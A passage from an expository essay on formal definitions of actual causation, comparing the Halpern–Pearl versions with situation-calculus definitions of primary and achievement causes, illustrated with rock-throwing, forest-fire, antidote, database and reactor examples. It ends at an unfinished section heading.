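We hold some facts as they actually were, change X, and see whether the outcome disappears. We can choose which facts to hold, but we can't change them. This version needs no counterpart to AC2(b), because if X and everything in W keep their actual values, nothing in the model has changed and the outcome occurs as before. Halpern requires the held facts to keep their actual values because people who blame Suzy and not Billy point to what actually happened, that her rock hit the bottle and his didn't.

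In all three versions W can be empty, which leaves the ordinary but-for test, so any single but-for cause is a cause under all of them. The modified version is the strictest of the three. Halpern proves that if an event is a cause under the modified version, or one member of a joint cause, then it is a cause by itself under both earlier versions.

It matters that we can hold only the values of variables fixed, not just any true statement. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a similar test that holds some feature of the actual world fixed, and he noticed a problem with it. "Billy threw if and only if the bottle broke" is true, since both things happened. If we hold that statement true and remove Billy's throw, the bottle can't have broken, so the test counts his throw as a cause. The same reasoning makes any actual event a cause of any other. Yablo answered that the feature must be natural,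 but Halpern and Pearl doubt that anyone can state this requirement formally. Halpern and Pass give a more general definition, in which the investigator chooses a language for stating the fixed facts. If that language can only list the values of variables, their definition reduces to Halpern's modified version.

### The rocks in five variables

The three-variable model of the rocks treated Suzy and Billy alike. Halpern and Pearl add two variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact. The equations are:

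- ST = 1 and BT = 1 (both throw)
- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's has not)
- BS = SH ∨ BH

In fact SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. The table gives the results of the main interventions.

| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove Suzy's throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove Suzy's throw, hold BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
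| Remove Billy's throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove Billy's throw, hold BH at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove Billy's throw, hold SH at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows the plain but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails because Billy's rock hits the bottle if she doesn't throw. In the third row, we again remove her throw but hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause under the modified test.

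To show that Billy's throw is not a cause, we have to check every set of facts we might hold fixed. Apart from the shattering, the available facts are ST = 1, SH = 1 and BH = 0, which give eight combinations, including holding none of them. In all eight, SH is 1, either because we hold it there or because it follows from Suzy's throw, so the bottle breaks even when Billy's throw is removed. Billy's throw is not part of a joint cause either. Any group of earlier events whose removal saves the bottle must include Suzy's throw or her hit, and each of those passes the test on its own, so AC3 excludes the larger group.

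The two earlier versions agree, but for different reasons. To test Suzy's throw, we can use the contingency that Billy doesn't throw. The bottle then breaks if she throws and survives if she doesn't, and returning other variables to their actual values makes no difference. To test Billy's throw, we can suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. This meets AC2(a), because the bottle survives if neither throws. But AC2(b) also requires the bottle to break when Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and BH is returned to its actual value of 0. Neither rock hits in that situation, so the bottle survives and Billy's throw doesn't meet the condition. No other contingency makes his throw a cause, because it can affect the bottle only through BH, and only when SH is 0, and in every such case returning BH to 0 saves the bottle.

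The same method works when something stops the backup early. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, describes two paths from the action to the outcome in such a case. Suzy's throw affects the window directly, and also indirectly by making Billy's throw unnecessary. Holding fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw blocks the indirect path and isolates the effect of the direct one. For the two assassins, we hold fixed the fact that the second didn't fire, so the dictator lives if the first doesn't shoot. Lewis's chains of dependence also handled the assassins, but they failed for the rocks.

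The imagined situation can be strange. Suzy doesn't throw, Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle, and his rock doesn't hit it. Halpern and Pearl describe a contingency as the breakdown of some mechanism in the model, as if someone had snatched Billy's rock out of the air. The contingency serves to isolate the effect of Suzy's throw, not to predict what would have happened without it.

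### Where the versions disagree

For the forest fire, let L be 1 if lightning strikes, MD be 1 if the arsonist drops a match, and FF be 1 if the forest burns. Either event is enough to start the fire, so FF = L ∨ MD, and both occur. Each is a cause under the original and updated versions, because the fire depends on it under the contingency that the other doesn't happen.

The modified version doesn't allow those contingencies, because the arsonist did drop the match and the lightning did strike. The forest still burns if we remove the lightning and hold the match fixed, but not if we remove both. So the pair L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 is a cause, and each event is only part of it. Halpern sees this as an advantage because it distinguishes this fire from one that needs both the match and the lightning, where each event is a but-for cause and so a cause by itself under all three versions. He adds that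 what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under his definition. The modified version therefore has to be applied to groups of actions as well as single ones, because testing only single actions would miss both the match and the lightning.

The counterexample that led to the updated version comes from Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if one man loads his partner's gun and the partner shoots, or if a third man loads and shoots his own gun. The first man loads the gun, but his partner never shoots. The third man shoots, and the prisoner dies. With LD for the loading, PS for the partner's shot, TS for the third man's shot and D for the death, the equation is:

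D = (LD ∧ PS) ∨ TS

In the actual case, the gun is loaded (LD = 1), the partner doesn't shoot (PS = 0), the third man does (TS = 1), and the prisoner dies (D = 1). Loading a gun that nobody fired clearly didn't cause the death. But the original version allows a contingency in which the partner shoots and the third man doesn't. The prisoner then dies if the gun is loaded and lives if it isn't, so the loading counts as a cause.

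Under the updated version, the death must also occur if we put only part of that contingency in place. If the third man doesn't shoot and the partner still doesn't either, the prisoner lives even though the gun is loaded, so the loading does not count as a cause. The modified version is simpler to apply. The third man did shoot and the partner did not, and if we hold either or both of those facts fixed and remove the loading, the prisoner still dies.

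Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, and Hitchcock both say that a better model could also rescue the original version. We can add a variable for whether a bullet leaves the partner's gun. Its actual value is 0. If we put it back to 0 under the contingency above, the prisoner survives even with the gun loaded, so AC2(b) now excludes the loading. The same repair worked for the rocks, where a variable for Billy's hit excluded his throw. Still, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, point to practical evidence for the updated version, which gave more intuitive results when researchers used it to find which part of a program caused it to violate its specification.

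Both earlier versions have trouble with an unnecessary antidote. An assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind and doesn't use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee anyway, and the victim drinks it and survives. Halpern credits this case to Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival, since there was nothing for it to counteract. Let AN be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, PO be 1 if the assassin adds the poison, and SV be 1 if the victim survives:

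SV = AN ∨ ¬PO

The original and updated versions allow us to suppose that the assassin did use the poison. Survival then depends on the antidote, so the antidote is a cause. The modified version doesn't allow this, and with no poison in the coffee, the victim survives without the antidote, whatever else we hold fixed.

This is only a partial improvement. If we change both facts, so that there is poison and no antidote, the victim dies, but changing either fact alone doesn't kill him. The antidote and the absence of poison are therefore a joint cause of his survival, just as the match and the lightning were of the fire. Halpern finds this "not so unreasonable" but accepts that intuitions may differ. For those who disagree, he suggests ranking situations by how normal they are and ignoring contingencies that are not at least as normal as what happened.

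| Action under test | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Match, with lightning also enough | Cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Antidote, with no poison | Cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause |

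An election gives another reason to hold facts only at their actual values. Suppose that one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. Under the earlier versions, the 17 winning votes are causes of the victory and the 2 losing votes are not. But if a third candidate runs and gets no votes, the 2 losing votes also become causes of the victory, as the philosopher Jonathan Livengood pointed out. This is because the earlier versions allow us to imagine that 8 of the winner's supporters switch to the third candidate, which makes the count 9, 2 and 8. If one of the loser's supporters had also voted for the third candidate, there would have been a tie. Under the modified version, the losing votes are not causes, because none of those 8 supporters actually switched.

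### How much computation each version needs

Testing one contingency is quick, because we only have to work through the equations in order, but there can be too many contingencies to test easily. Suppose a model has 20 two-valued variables besides the action and the outcome. Under the modified version, we either hold each variable at its actual value or leave it alone, which gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Under the earlier versions, we can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Each of those that meets AC2(a) then needs the further checks in AC2(b).

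Computer scientists classify such problems by the kind of search they need. A problem is in NP if someone given the right answer can confirm it quickly, even if finding it is slow. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves all of them quickly. A problem in Σ₂ᵖ can be harder, because even confirming a proposed answer may require searching through many possibilities. D₁ᵖ combines a question in NP with one of the opposite kind, where a counterexample is quick to confirm. D₂ᵖ combines a question in Σ₂ᵖ with one of the opposite kind.

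| Version | One variable as the cause | Joint causes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete if all variables have two values, otherwise Σ₂ᵖ-complete | The same, because causes are always single |
| Updated | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᵖ-complete |

The results for the original version come from Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz. They and, independently, Hopkins also proved that its causes always involve a single variable, so AC3 holds automatically. Causes under the updated version can involve several variables, so AC3 has to be checked. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved the results for that version and showed that limiting the variables to two values doesn't make the problem easier. One reason is that AC2(bᵘ) requires checking every part of the contingency.

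Halpern proved the complexity results for the modified version. If someone proposes which facts to hold fixed and what value to give the action, we can check whether the outcome disappears in a single pass through the equations, with no second condition to search through. For joint causes, we also have to check that no smaller group would be enough, which moves the problem from NP to D₁ᵖ.

These are worst-case results, and they hardly matter for a record with six actions. For larger models, *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) uses the modified version and searches with programs that solve logical formulas. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) instead offers approximate algorithms whose precision the user can adjust. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the modified version partly because it requires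 less computation and handles preemption better. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* also adopts it. The earlier versions are still in use. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) sets out all three versions for fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures of parts combine into the failure of a system.

### Whether the extra variables decide the answer

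Halpern and Pearl's definition identified Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, as a cause only after they added variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Someone could object that this assumes the answer, because if we already know that Suzy's rock hit and Billy's didn't, we hardly need a definition to work out who broke the bottle.

Halpern and Pearl take the objection seriously. They consider a model in which BS has three values, for an intact bottle, a bottle broken by Suzy's rock and a bottle broken by Billy's. They say that this "borders on cheating", because we would need to know the actual cause to give BS its value. In reply to the objection about SH and BH, they offer a model that never mentions whose rock hit. It records only whether a rock hits the bottle at each moment and whether the bottle is broken by then. Leaving out a final moment at which nobody throws, the equations are:

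- H₁ = ST and BS₁ = H₁
- H₂ = BT ∧ ¬BS₁ and BS₂ = BS₁ ∨ H₂

At both moments, a thrown rock hits if the bottle isn't already broken, and a broken bottle stays broken. Under the modified version, we hold fixed the fact that no rock hit at the second moment, so H₂ = 0. The bottle is then intact at the end if we remove Suzy's throw, but if we remove Billy's instead, it still breaks at the first moment, whichever facts we hold fixed.

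I think this answers the objection for the rocks. The model needs only the order of the throws and a general rule about rocks and bottles, and an investigator can establish both without first deciding who caused the damage. The same is true of the database, where the time of each command and the rule for deleting tables are enough to show that B's command removed nothing.

But the choice of variables can still change the verdict when the facts are the same. Halpern shows this with the match and the lightning. Suppose we add a variable MO for "the match burns the forest without lightning":

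- MO = MD ∧ ¬L
- FF = L ∨ MO

The actual value of MO is 0, since there was lightning. If we hold MO at 0 and remove the lightning, the forest survives, so the lightning is a cause. Removing the match changes nothing as long as there is lightning, so the match is no longer a cause, or even part of one, under any of the three versions. If we instead add variables for all three possibilities (match only, lightning only, and both), each event becomes a cause by itself under the modified version. The modified version can therefore make the pair a joint cause, each event a cause by itself, or the lightning the only cause, depending on which variables we include.

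Halpern defends these results by arguing that including only MO shows that we care how the fire came about only to the extent that lightning was responsible. This seems to give whoever builds the model too much freedom. An arsonist's lawyer would have reason to include MO and leave out its counterpart for lightning. If a model has a variable for one candidate acting alone, it is reasonable to require one for the other. The rock-throwing model meets this requirement because it includes both SH and BH, and the difference between them comes from whose rock arrived first.

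Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar case from Hall, in which an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join again further on, and the train arrives. If one variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If each track has its own variable, we can hold fixed the fact that the train was not on the left-hand track. Without the flip, the train is then on neither track and doesn't arrive, so the flip is a cause. Halpern and Pearl ask whether a change of representation can turn a non-cause into a cause, and answer, "It can and it should!" Two variables represent two mechanisms, either of which could fail by itself, and a single variable can't represent such a failure.

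They also allow the modeller to rule out some combinations of values, which helps with another odd result involving delays. Their definition handles Bennett's forest fire well. The April rain is a cause of there being a fire in June, but not of there being a fire at all. But suppose a noise makes Suzy throw slightly later, though still before Billy. In the moment-by-moment model, the noise counts as a cause of the bottle's breaking, and not just of its breaking later, because the definition allows a contingency in which Suzy's rock hits the bottle at the earlier moment without breaking it. If the modeller rules out that combination, the noise no longer counts as a cause of the breaking.

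Verdicts therefore depend on modeling choices that someone has to defend. According to Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, the world determines which equations are correct once we have chosen the variables, and we can in principle check them by experiment. But the choice of variables is partly subjective. After a serious car crash, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road while a sociologist blames the pub where the driver got drunk, and each can build a correct model. Still, a lawyer who blames faulty brakes must be able to justify a model that focuses on brakes, and the other side can attack it. Halpern and Pearl consider this a strength, because it turns a dispute about the meaning of "cause" into a dispute about which model better represents the situation.

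That defence would be weak if someone could keep reversing the verdict by adding more variables. Halpern examines additions that preserve all the relations among the existing variables. He shows that, under suitable assumptions about which situations are normal, an added variable can change the verdict from "yes" to "no", but further additions can't change it back.

### When an action creates the danger it removes

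A second antidote case is harder, because no version gives the intuitive answer. The bodyguard again puts an antidote in the coffee. This time the assassin adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. The equations are:

- AN = 1
- PO = AN (the assassin adds poison only if there is an antidote)
- SV = AN ∨ ¬PO

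Without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the victim would have survived anyway. The antidote therefore fails the plain but-for test, which seems right, since it only neutralised a danger it had brought about. But all three versions allow us to hold fixed the fact that there was poison in the coffee. If we do that and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so every version wrongly counts the antidote as a cause of survival, even though the same method corrects the but-for test for Suzy.

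Hitchcock's 2021 chapter has a similar case. Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy blocks it. Few people would say that Suzy's throw caused the window to stay intact, and in a model with variables only for the throw, the block and the window, the throw is not a cause. But suppose we add a variable for whether her rock is flying towards the window, and hold it at its actual value. Without her throw, Billy has no reason to block, yet a rock is already in the air, so the window breaks. Her throw now counts as a cause of the window staying intact. Hall's boulder gives the same result if we hold fixed the fact that it was about to hit the hiker.

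Halpern accepts that no version handles the second antidote case by itself, and he again appeals to normality. The antidote passes the test only because of a situation in which the bodyguard adds no antidote and the assassin poisons the coffee anyway. That situation contradicts the story about the assassin's motives, and Halpern argues that we should ignore it because it is much less normal than what happened. The modeller can treat the blocked rock in much the same way, by ruling out the combination of values in which the rock is in flight although nobody threw it.

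This reply also undermines the verdict on Suzy. Her throw passes the modified version only because of a situation in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and doesn't hit it. That contradicts the story too, since Billy's aim was perfect. A defender could say that even good throwers sometimes miss, whereas this assassin had no reason to use the poison without the antidote. This is plausible for rocks, but less so for a delete command, which almost never fails to remove a table that exists. The updated version avoids the problem for Suzy because it also allows the contingency that Billy doesn't throw, which isn't abnormal.

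## Removing the backups along with the cause

It seems more natural to suppose that Billy isn't there at all than to suppose, as Halpern's modified version does, that his accurate throw misses. But a method that removes backups needs a way to identify which action is the backup.

### The same process in different surroundings

Lewis's answer in the *Postscripts* was quasi-dependence. He started from the idea that whether one event causes another depends only on the process between them and the laws of nature, not on what else is nearby. To judge Suzy's throw, we consider other cases, real or imaginary, where exactly the same process occurs under the same laws but in different surroundings. In most of them nobody else is throwing rocks, so the shattering depends on the throw. The actual shattering therefore quasi-depends on Suzy's throw, and Lewis counted quasi-dependence as a link in a causal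 chain.

However, the shattering doesn't quasi-depend on Billy's throw. His rock flies through the place where the bottle used to be, so no copy of that process includes a rock striking a bottle.

An engineer could similarly test the two database agents by running each one alone on a copy of the database. A's command deletes the table on the copy, just as it did on the live system. B's command also deletes the table on the copy, but this process didn't occur on the live system, where B's command found no table. If the log records only that each agent sent a command, not what the command did, the engineer can't see this difference and both agents look like causes.

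In cases of trumping, the preempted process may look the same as it would if it were the only one. The sergeant's order reaches the soldiers and they advance, just as they would if he were the only one shouting. The advance would then depend on his order, so the actual advance quasi-depends on it, and the sergeant wrongly counts as a cause alongside the major. Bernstein's point about the safe might correct the verdict on the soldiers, if something in their brains discards the sergeant's order, but it doesn't help with Morgana's spell.

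### The action that made the outcome true for the last time

A record of actions gives another way to tell the cause from the backup, because it shows which came first. In 2018, Batusov and Soutchanski, in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, based a definition on this order. Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, restated it in a more convenient form. An action is the primary cause of an outcome if:

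- the outcome was false just before the action;
- the outcome was true just after it;
- the outcome stayed true until the end of the record.

In symbols, action a at position t is the primary cause of φ in record s if there is a situation sₐ at position t such that

S0 < do(a, sₐ) ≤ s ∧ ¬φ[sₐ] ∧ ∀s′ (do(a, sₐ) ≤ s′ ≤ s → φ[s′])

Here sₐ is the situation just before the action, and s′ ranges over every situation from just after the action to the end of the record. Because the record is a single sequence, an outcome can have at most one primary cause.

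In the database case, A's deletion at 10:02 is the primary cause of the table being gone, whether B stood down at 10:05 or sent a delete command that had nothing to delete. By contrast, the but-for test gave different results in those two versions when the other actions stayed fixed.

Earlier actions can also be causes if they made the primary cause possible or effective. To find them, we replace the outcome with a new one: "the primary cause was possible, and the original outcome would follow it." We then look for the primary cause of this new outcome in the record before the original primary cause. We repeat the search until we reach a condition that was already true at the start. A could delete the table only while connected, so A's connecting at 10:00 is also a cause, but opening the log file is not. Batusov and Soutchanski call the actions found this way the achievement causal chain,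 and each action in it an achievement cause.

In Khan and Lespérance's example, a robot starts out holding a block. It drops the block, which doesn't break. It then quenches the block (cools it rapidly, which makes it fragile), quenches a second block, picks up the first one and drops it again. This time it breaks.

The second drop is the primary cause. It could break the block only if the robot was holding the block and the block was fragile, so the causal chain also includes picking up the block and quenching it. The robot could pick up the block only if its hand was empty, so the chain also includes the first drop. The chain therefore contains every action except quenching the second block.

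If the block had been fragile from the start, the first drop would have broken it and would be the only cause. Someone who knows every action but not the block's initial state can't tell which chain is right. The robot in the example knows that only glass blocks start out fragile, so it can find out by checking the material afterwards.

An achievement cause doesn't have to change anything physical. In another example from the same paper, a thief goes to a bank, waits in the queue, peeks at a customer's PIN, leaves the queue, steals the customer's card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. The causes of the thief having $500 are going to the bank, peeking, stealing the card and withdrawing the money. Peeking is included because the thief couldn't withdraw the money without knowing the PIN.

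### A repair as a cause of failure

The definition sometimes includes too much. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* illustrates this with a power plant whose cooling system fails, is repaired and fails again. The outcome to be explained is that the system is out of order at the end.

| Position | Action | Cooling system afterwards | Achievement cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
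| 0 | Measure radiation | Working | No |
| 1 | Cooling system fails | Failed | Yes |
| 2 | Repair cooling system | Working | Yes |
| 3 | Measure radiation | Working | No |
| 4 | Cooling system fails | Failed | Yes, primary |
| 5 | Measure radiation | Failed | No |

In this model, the cooling system can fail only if it is working. The second failure therefore depended on the repair, and the repair depended on the first failure, so both are causes.

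It is strange to say that repairing the cooling system caused it to be out of order, since it would have been out of order without the repair. A defender could correctly say that the repair made the second failure possible, but the outcome in question is that the system is out of order at the end, not that it failed twice. Calling the robot's first drop a cause has the same problem. If the robot had kept hold of the block, it could still have broken the block by quenching it and then dropping it.

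The result also depends on a small modelling choice. We allowed a delete command to run even when the table was already missing. If we likewise allow a failed cooling system to fail again with no effect, the second failure can happen without the repair, and that failure becomes the only cause. Changing the preconditions can therefore lengthen or shorten the causal chain even when the events in the plant are the same.

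### Where order is enough and where it isn't

Batusov and Soutchanski apply their definition to a forest fire that either a match or lightning is enough to start. If the arsonist drops the match before the lightning strikes, only the match is in the causal chain. If the lightning strikes first, only the lightning is. If the story doesn't give the order, they check every order consistent with the story.

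This leads to a theorem about Halpern's modified version, for causal models translated into records in which each action computes the value of one variable. Under the modified version, an event is a cause by itself if and only if it is in the chain for every possible order. It is part of a cause, possibly a joint one, if and only if it is in the chain for at least one order. In the forest fire, the match and the lightning are each in the chain for two of the four possible orders, so each is only part of a joint cause.

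The definition ignores backups that never act. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and dies. A second assassin would have poisoned the coffee if the first hadn't. The record contains only the poisoning and the drinking, and both are causes. According to Batusov and Soutchanski, the second assassin played no role, however reliable he was.

The order of the actions gives the wrong answer if the later action is the one that takes effect. Suppose the sergeant shouts "Advance!" a second before the major does, but the soldiers wait to hear from the major before they obey. If the model's only rule is that soldiers can advance once they have heard an order to advance, the sergeant's shout made the advance possible and the major's changed nothing, so the sergeant is a cause and the major isn't. To correct this, the model must include a fact about whose order is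 in force, similar to Halpern and Pearl's variables for whose rock hit the bottle.

Batusov and Soutchanski argue that many disagreements about causation disappear once we model the events faithfully. In one of their examples, an engineer switches a train from one track to another before the tracks rejoin. In their model, the train can pass the first junction and reach its destination by either track, and no later action requires a particular switch position, so flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival. But we could describe the same journey with separate actions for entering the left and right tracks, each possible only when the switch is set for it. Flipping the switch would then make the next action possible, so it would be a cause. Both descriptions seem faithful, so the choice of actions can matter as much as the choice of variables in a causal model.

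### Asking what would have happened without the chain

So far the definition doesn't include what would have happened otherwise. To connect it with the but-for test, Khan and Soutchanski remove the last action in the chain and everything after it, including any backups, and check whether the outcome still occurs. They prove that the resulting definition of a cause picks out the same chain as the 2018 definition.

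This check adds very little, because it can't fail. The last action in the chain is the primary cause, and by definition the outcome is false just before it, so the outcome will always be absent if we cut the record at that point.

They also prove that an action is an achievement cause if the outcome depends on it under their improved but-for test, which removes the action along with any later actions that become impossible without it. The chain therefore includes every action that passes this test. It can also include causes that a backup hides and, as the cooling record shows, other actions as well.

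They also model the rocks, with separate actions for throwing and hitting. The causes are the throw and the hit of the person whose rock hits first, regardless of who threw first. This avoids the modified version's strange supposition about Billy's rock. Their program found the chain in less than 0.02 seconds on examples with about 20 blocks.

Liu and Belle (2025), in *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?*, wanted a simpler definition that is actually based on what would have happened otherwise. They define a cause as the shortest opening stretch of the record whose removal prevents the outcome.

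Suppose a robot picks up one object and then another, and the outcome is that it holds at least one of them. Removing the first pick-up makes no difference, because the robot still picks up the second object. The cause is therefore both pick-ups together, even though the first one achieved the outcome. Liu and Belle compare this with how the modified version treats the match and the lightning as a joint cause.

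They prove that their stretch always contains the whole achievement causal chain, but it can also include backups and irrelevant actions. The table shows the verdicts for the command version of the database case, in which the but-for test finds no cause.

| Step | Passes the but-for test? | In the achievement causal chain? | In Liu and Belle's stretch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A connects | No | Yes | Yes |
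| 2. A opens a log file | No | No | Yes |
| 3. A deletes the table | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. B connects | No | No | Yes |
| 5. B sends a delete command | No | No | No |
| 6. A closes the log file | No | No | No |

The achievement causal chain gives the most sensible answer here. Liu and Belle's definition is simpler to state, but an investigator using it to find out what A did wrong would have to separate the deletion from the three other steps.

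### When the record leaves out how an action turned out

These definitions assume that the record shows what each action did, but often it shows only what the agent tried to do. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) extends the definition to such records by considering every way the actions could have turned out.

In their example, a robot sends a message and then moves through three locations in turn. Entering either of the first two may leave the robot vulnerable to interference. At the end the robot is vulnerable, but the record doesn't show when that happened. Of the four possible runs, we can rule out the one in which the robot stays safe throughout. In two of the others, the first move makes it vulnerable. In the remaining one, the second move does, but the first move is still a cause because the robot had to reach the first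 location before the second.

The first move is therefore a cause in every run that fits the outcome, so in the paper's terms it *certainly causes* the outcome. The second move is a cause in only one of those runs, so it *possibly causes* the outcome. Sending the message and making the last move are not causes in any run.

The number of runs can double with each uncertain action, so 20 such actions could give about a million. The method avoids listing them all by working backwards through the record one action at a time.

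### The modified but-for test

*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* brings the but-for test back as a way of checking a cause that we have already found. We remove the primary cause, then its backups one at a time, until nothing in the record is producing the outcome:

1. Find the primary cause of the outcome.
2. Replace it with a no-op at the same moment.
3. Look for a primary cause of the same outcome in the altered record.
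4. If there is one, it was a backup. Replace it with a no-op and return to step 3.
5. If there isn't one, stop and check whether the outcome is still there.

The paper calls the final record *defused*. A given outcome and original record have only one defused record, because each pass finds at most one primary cause.

In the command version of the database case, the first pass replaces A's deletion. B's command then deletes the table and becomes the primary cause. The second pass replaces B's command too, so the table survives in the defused record. In the stand-down version, B still does nothing after the first pass, so the table survives and the loop ends.

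The paper's test is designed for quantities that change continuously, such as the temperature of a reactor core. These need a different way of finding the primary cause, because the outcome may come true between two actions. If someone turns up a thermostat, the room may reach the chosen temperature ten minutes later, just after someone else has closed a drawer.

The paper therefore uses contexts, which are conditions that determine how a quantity changes. Only one context can hold at a time. To find the primary cause, we first find the period in which the outcome became true and stayed true, then identify the context that held in that period. The primary cause is the action that brought about that context. In the thermostat example, that action is turning up the thermostat, even though closing the drawer came later.

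#### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 7.7 concerns outcomes that depend on one such quantity, such as "the core is at 1,000 degrees or more". Suppose the outcome φ has a primary cause in the original record, and let s′ be the defused record. If none of the contexts that affect the quantity held at the start, then

¬(φ is true at the end of s′ ∧ s′ is executable)

So either the outcome has disappeared, or the defused record contains an action that was impossible when it was taken.

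Suppose the loop has finished, the defused record is executable, and the outcome is still there. No context held at the start, so some action in the record must have brought about the context that produced the outcome. That action is a primary cause, so the loop should have replaced it and continued, which contradicts the assumption that it had finished.

### A reactor with two faults

The paper's main example is the nuclear plant from the earlier discussion of no-ops. The core starts at −50 degrees and stays there while everything is working. Its temperature rises by 35 degrees a second if only the pipe has ruptured, by 55 if only the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened. The outcome is a core temperature of 1,000 degrees or more when the record ends.

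| Time | Event | Core temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Pipe ruptures | −50 |
| 15 seconds | Cooling system fails | 300 |
| 20 seconds | Someone measures the radiation | 800 |
| 22 seconds | Core reaches the threshold | 1,000 |
| 26 seconds | Someone fixes the pipe | 1,400 |

Measuring the radiation was the last action before the core reached the threshold, but it had no effect on the temperature. Both faults were present when the core reached 1,000 degrees, and the cooling failure, at 15 seconds, was the second of the two to occur. The cooling failure is therefore the primary cause.

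The plain but-for test already works for this record. Without the cooling failure, the core heats by 35 degrees a second for 21 seconds and reaches only 685 degrees. The loop stops after one pass, with the rupture still in the defused record.

We need a variant that isn't in the paper to show the loop doing more. It keeps the paper's heating rates and the times of the two faults, but nobody fixes the pipe and the record ends at 40 seconds.

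| Faults in the record | Temperature rise | Temperature at 40 seconds | At least 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (what happened) | 35 × 10 + 100 × 25 | 2,800 | Yes |
| Rupture only | 35 × 35 | 1,175 | Yes |
| Cooling failure only | 55 × 25 | 1,325 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | −50 | No |

The cooling failure is again the primary cause, since the core still reaches the threshold at 22 seconds with both faults present. If we replace the cooling failure with a no-op, the core still reaches 1,175 degrees, so the plain but-for test fails. The rupture is now the primary cause, because it alone heats the core past the threshold, at 35 seconds. The loop then replaces the rupture too, and the core stays at −50 degrees.

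In this variant the backup came before the cause. The rupture in the reactor had already started a process that could raise the temperature past the threshold without any further action, so removing only the actions after the cause would miss this backup. A backup can't come before the cause when only actions change the outcome, because the outcome is false just before the primary cause and, if the primary cause does nothing, remains false until a later action makes it true.

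#### The two exceptions

The theorem doesn't apply if one of the faults was present before the record began. Suppose the record starts at 0 seconds with the pipe already ruptured, the cooling system fails at 15 seconds, and the record ends at 40. If we remove the cooling failure, the core still reaches 1,350 degrees. No action in the record ruptured the pipe, so the loop has nothing else to remove and stops with the core above the threshold. An investigator would face the same problem with a log that started too late.

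The other exception is a defused record that isn't executable. Suppose someone fixes the pipe at 40 seconds, the very end of our variant. Once the loop has removed the rupture, there is no ruptured pipe to fix, so the repair is impossible. The record therefore isn't executable, and the theorem holds for it whatever the temperature. If we drop the repair, we can see that the core would have stayed cold.

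Dropping impossible actions matters more if a backup remains. Suppose that in the command version of the database case, A confirms at 10:03 that the table is missing, which is possible only if it is. Once we replace A's deletion, the confirmation is impossible. The paper defines primary causes only for executable records, so the loop stops before it reaches B's command. Khan and Soutchanski's rule, which removes actions that have become impossible, would drop the confirmation and let the loop continue.

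### What passing the test establishes

The loop can't discover the cause of an outcome, because its first step is to find the primary cause by another method. It also can't show that we labelled the cause and the backup correctly. Suppose we swapped the labels, calling B's command the cause of the missing table and A's deletion the backup. Removing B's command would leave the table missing, and removing A's deletion as well would save it, so the final record would be the same as before. We identify A as the cause by the rule about which action made the outcome true for the last time, and the loop assumes that rule.

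The paper acknowledges a related weakness. Its analysis is "not meant to be a proof of correctness", because a clearly wrong definition would also pass. Suppose we define the cause as the last action in the record that isn't a no-op. In the paper's reactor record, that is the repair of the pipe. We replace it with a no-op, then do the same to the radiation measurement, the cooling failure and finally the rupture. The core stays at −50 degrees, so the outcome disappears as the theorem requires, even though repairing the pipe didn't overheat the core.

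Any definition that keeps listing actions until nothing is left will pass. The test still rules out definitions that stop too early, such as one that lists only the radiation measurement.

We could catch the mistake about the repair by putting back only the supposed cause after defusing the record, then seeing whether the outcome returns. The core doesn't heat up when we put back the repair, but it reaches 1,325 degrees when we put back the cooling failure in our variant. This check would not settle the dispute over the database, because B's command deletes the table if we put it back alone.

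#### Whether the rupture was a backup

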